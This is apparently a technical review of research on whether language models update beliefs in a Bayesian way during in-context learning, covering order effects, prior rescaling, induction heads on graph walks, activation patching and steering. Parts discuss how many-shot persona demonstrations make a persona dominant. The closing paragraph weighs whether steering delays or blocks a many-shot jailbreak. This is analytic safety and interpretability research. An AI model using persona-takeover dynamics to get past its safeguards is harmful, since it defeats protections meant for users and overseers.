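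Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the persona experiments, had a discount factor of 0.47, or a memory of 1.9 tosses. If it discounted persona demonstrations in the same way, a persona that started at log-odds of −4 and gained 1 from the first demonstration could not get above −2.1, and so could not become dominant, however long the prompt. Personas do become dominant in this model, so the coin result does not apply to them. The model may have discounted old tosses this heavily because the coin's rate could change, which makes forgetting sensible. In Li and colleagues' tests, where the coin did not change, a record of 64 tosses had as much influence as 20 to 53 new ones across nine models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

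Gupta and colleagues attribute most deviations from Bayesian predictions to poor priors rather than faulty updating. This is accurate only if the forgetting counts as part of the Bayesian model. They explicitly claim only that the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are Bayesian.

### Bayesian on average

A model whose predictions depend on the order of exchangeable data cannot match the Bayesian prediction for every ordering. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this and measure the resulting loss of accuracy in bits, as the extra log loss compared with a Bayesian predictor. For example, a model that puts the probability of heads at 0.58 when the correct value is 0.50 has an extra log loss of about 0.02 bits per toss.

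The average excess loss from using one ordering of the data is provably the sum of the excess loss of the prediction averaged over all orderings and a penalty for using a single ordering instead of that average. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 0.7, and a model predicts 0.5 after one ordering and 0.9 after the other. The averaged prediction matches the Bayesian one, so its excess loss is zero. The individual predictions have excess losses of 0.12 and 0.22 bits, so using only one ordering adds 0.17 bits on average.

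Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on random sequences of two or four symbols. These are the costs after 256 symbols:

| Task | Model | One ordering | Average over orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 7B | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Two symbols | 14B | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Four symbols | 7B | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Four symbols | 14B | 0.022 | 0.005 |

Averaging over orderings removes roughly 80 to 90 percent of the models' departure from Bayesian prediction. This comparison is approximate because the paper measures the divergence in opposite directions in the two cases. The departure is small even with a single ordering, so the models predict well without averaging.

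Averaging can hide violations of the martingale property in the same way. Suppose a model's prediction drifts as it generates its own tosses, from 0.6 to 0.7 after one ordering of the record and from 0.6 to 0.5 after another. The model violates the property in both cases, but the average stays at 0.6. Bigelow and colleagues average over 100 random sequences of demonstrations, so their curves would not show such violations.

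The order effects come largely from how the network represents position. When Chlon and colleagues gave every demonstration the same position numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of 21, though the predictions became slightly worse. Small networks they trained without position information gave the same prediction for every ordering.

They also compared the models with a non-Bayesian alternative that predicts each symbol according to its frequency so far. After four symbols, both models were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the frequency-based one. After 256 symbols, the two predictions were nearly the same, so the comparison could no longer distinguish them. When they added one to each count in the alternative, even the early difference almost disappeared. Adding one to each count is the Bayesian solution for a uniform prior, so a mechanism that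 only counts and smooths can make exactly Bayesian predictions.

### Giving the prior less than full weight

The belief-dynamics model adds evidence to the prior log-odds without changing their weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a law in which new evidence also rescales what the model already believed:

final log-odds = (1 + a) × existing log-odds + effect of the evidence

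The a in this law is unrelated to the steering coefficient in the belief-dynamics model. Bayes' rule requires a = 0, so the existing log-odds count exactly once. If a is negative, the model underweights its prior.

In their experiments, a model is given a proposed answer to a problem. For example, it has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator reports 137 instead of the correct 127. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer before and after the report. In the arithmetic tests, 1 + a was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models, and it was higher when the answer came from a user than from a tool.

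Weights this low can reverse a conclusion. If the existing log-odds are −4 and the evidence adds 3, Bayes' rule gives −1, a probability of 0.27. With a weight of 0.4 on the existing log-odds, the result is −1.6 + 3 = 1.4, a probability of 0.80.

The consequences for additivity depend on when the rescaling happens. Take two steering strengths whose log-odds differ by 1.5 before any demonstrations:

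- If the model rescales its prior once, when it reads the whole set of demonstrations, a weight of 0.4 shrinks the gap to 0.6 at the first demonstration and leaves it there. The additive formula would fail only between zero demonstrations and one, and just one of the 25 demonstration counts in the persona grid is zero.
- If the model rescales at every demonstration, with a weight of 0.65, the gap is 0.98 after one demonstration, 0.17 after five and 0.02 after ten. Steering would then hardly affect crossovers beyond the tenth demonstration.
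- If a persistent vector adds its shift after the rescaling, the gap stays at 1.5. Steering and demonstrations would still be additive, but the original prior would lose influence as evidence arrived.

The good fits to the persona grid count against repeated rescaling of the steering term but are compatible with the other two possibilities. Kawada and Kellis found order effects with successive pieces of evidence, and a combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate ones. However, the proposed answer has not been demonstrated, and nobody has measured *a* in the persona task. A fitted weight below 1 could also arise if the prior researchers measured in one prompt differed from the prior operating in another.

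The same study suggests that an answer's probability may not reflect the model's belief. Models that correctly rejected a proposed answer to a logic problem when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem, so their stated judgment had little influence on their answers.

### Voting by attention

A mechanism with no prior or likelihood can produce nearly the same persona curves. Transformers draw on earlier text through attention heads, components that distribute a fixed total of attention over earlier positions. Suppose each demonstration gets an equal share and the rest of the prompt gets as much as 32 demonstrations. The demonstrations' combined share is then N/(N + 32). If the persona's log-odds are −4 plus 12 times this share, the probabilities are close to those from the belief-dynamics model with the earlier illustrative values:

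| Demonstrations N | Belief dynamics, −4 + √N | Attention share, −4 + 12N/(N + 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At whole-number counts, the curves differ by at most 7 percentage points. They stay close when a steering term of 1.5 per unit of m is added to both. At m = −1, the first curve crosses over at 30 demonstrations and the second at 27. At m = −3, they cross over at 72 and 78. Later demonstrations have less effect because a fixed amount of attention is being divided, so explaining the decline doesn't require a theory of discounted evidence.

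This mechanism is invented, but Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found a broadly similar process in Gemma-2 2B. On five few-shot tasks, the model first represented each example in the context of the preceding ones, then combined information from the examples in higher layers. Copying earlier answers would not work on the persona questions, because half of the persona's answers are "Yes" and half are "No". A voting mechanism would therefore have to give more weight to relevant statements or extract something more general from each demonstration.

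### Copying on a graph

The dispute over copying has centered on a task that Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which copying does work. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and generated a random walk that always moved to a neighboring word. Llama-3.1-8B received only the list of words from the walk. After about 1,000 words, it assigned roughly 90 percent of its probability to valid neighbors. Its internal representations of the words, plotted in two dimensions, had also come to resemble the grid. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had inferred the grid's structure and was using it to predict.

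*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads record the preceding word at each position. Induction heads then find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed them. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" at the next "apple". Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbors, so every word the circuit copies is a valid answer.

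To test this, Arditi identified the relevant heads with a method from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) and switched them off. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.60 without the top four induction heads and to 0.40 without the top 32. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, it fell to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

The grid-like picture may be a by-product of the same circuit. Previous-token heads mix each word's representation with that of a neighbor. Arditi gave the 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbors' vectors. This single step produced a clear grid. The toy model doesn't explain why the grid appears so late in the real model, whose previous-token heads are active from the start.

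Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, found that the geometry also contributes to the predictions. Removing the three dimensions that contained most of the geometry reduced accuracy from 89 to 70 percent, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. Removing the top 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28 percent, and removing both the heads and the three dimensions reduced it to 20 percent, close to the 19 percent expected by chance. Copying heads therefore account for most of the performance.

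Copying and Bayesian inference can be compatible. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that transformers trained on random sequences develop induction heads that compute accurate probabilities from how often each symbol has followed another. With suitable smoothing, those frequencies are the Bayesian prediction for a learner who considers every possible set of transition probabilities. Such a learner has no concept of a grid. Unlike a model that had inferred the grid, it could not predict a move between two neighbors that had never appeared consecutively.

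### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that both mechanisms operate. They gave Llama-3.1-8B alternating stretches of two random walks, one on the grid and one on a ring of 16 words. They fitted the belief-dynamics formula, with an added floor and ceiling, to the model's accuracy on each graph. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which has 24 connections compared with the ring's 16. They interpret this as a penalty for complexity, which they say copying cannot explain.

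Two graphs are too few to support that conclusion. The researchers describe the priors with two parameters, a baseline and a penalty per bit of complexity, which could fit any two priors exactly. A positive penalty means only that the grid's prior was lower than the ring's. The graphs also differ in how often a walk repeats each move. Counting both directions, the grid has 48 possible moves and the ring has 32, so a 1,400-word walk repeats each move about 29 times on the grid and 44 times on the ring. More repetition could help a copying circuit learn the ring sooner. Testing the complexity explanation would require many graphs that vary in complexity but not in repetition.

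Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the grid's crossover came later as the ring's share of the text increased. A copying model would also predict this, because with less grid text there are fewer grid moves to copy. They compared versions of the belief formula with each other but not with a copying model.

Their geometry score measures how far apart connected words are in the model's activations, so it should fall as the model learns the graph, but it rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 after 1,400 words. The reported uncertainty is 0.076, so the rise may not be real, but the result does not support the claim that the geometry develops together with accuracy. Plots of the activations do show both graphs at once, in separate dimensions, when the prompt contains equal amounts of each. Running Arditi's mixing procedure on both graphs together would show whether copying can produce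 the same picture.

The interventions on activations are more direct evidence. In activation patching, the researchers replaced the activation at the last word of a ring prompt with the one from a grid prompt that ended in the same word. A score of 0 means the preference for the ring was unchanged, and 1 means the model fully adopted the grid prompt's preference. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. A score near 1 is almost guaranteed at layer 30, because by then the activation contains nearly everything that determines the output.

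Patching also raised the scores of grid neighbors that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. The researchers take this as evidence against simple copying. But the patched activation came from a long grid prompt, where those neighbors had almost certainly appeared next to that word many times. The model's copying circuit could have found the answer while processing the grid prompt, before the researchers transferred the activation. To rule this out, they would have to remove those pairings from the grid prompt.

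The steering experiment added the average difference between activations in grid and ring prompts to new ring prompts. At a strength of 5, this recovered 0.449 of the difference between the two graphs, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels recovered almost nothing. The effect was close to 0.09 per unit at every positive strength reported, which fits a linear steering term. At a strength of −5, the effect was only −0.192, less than half of what the same line predicts.

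The result shows that a single direction carries information about which graph is in use, but not that the model has inferred the graph's structure. The central words of the grid have more neighbors, so they occur more often in grid walks than in ring walks. A vector that only made those words more likely everywhere would still favor grid neighbors on average. The actual vector had much less effect on specific connections missing from the prompt, where knowledge of the structure would matter most.

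### A description of behavior

Defenders of the belief-update account can reply that it describes what a model does, whatever mechanism produces the behavior. Cognitive scientists use Bayesian models of people in this way. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian models can be useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, partly because the system's departures from it are informative. On this view, induction heads or voting by attention would explain how a network carries out an approximately Bayesian update.

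This is a reasonable defense of the demonstration term, but if the formula only describes behavior, a good fit is no evidence that the model stores a probability for the persona, or that demonstrations and steering vectors change the same internal quantity. The defense works less well for the steering term, whose derivation assumes a linear readout inside the network.

Claims about a model's internal beliefs need a different kind of evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) separate four requirements: a model must act as Bayes' rule prescribes, represent the right beliefs, act because of those beliefs, and turn them into choices in the right way. They tested versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommended flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. A version trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian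 assistant matched that assistant's choice 84 percent of the time. A version trained on the users' actual choices matched it 69 percent of the time, and the original model was near chance.

A model can represent a belief without fully using it. The researchers could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, but changing those beliefs altered the recommendations as expected only in the version trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant, and even there only partly.

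A purely behavioral account is also less reliable outside the range in which researchers have tested it. With the illustrative values used above, steering at m = −6 lowers the persona's starting log-odds to −13. The belief-dynamics model predicts that the persona will still take over after 169 demonstrations. In the attention mechanism, demonstrations can add at most 12 to the log-odds, so the persona would never take over. The two formulas agree closely at every strength from −3 to 3, but at −6 one predicts that steering only delays a many-shot jailbreak and the other predicts that steering blocks it.
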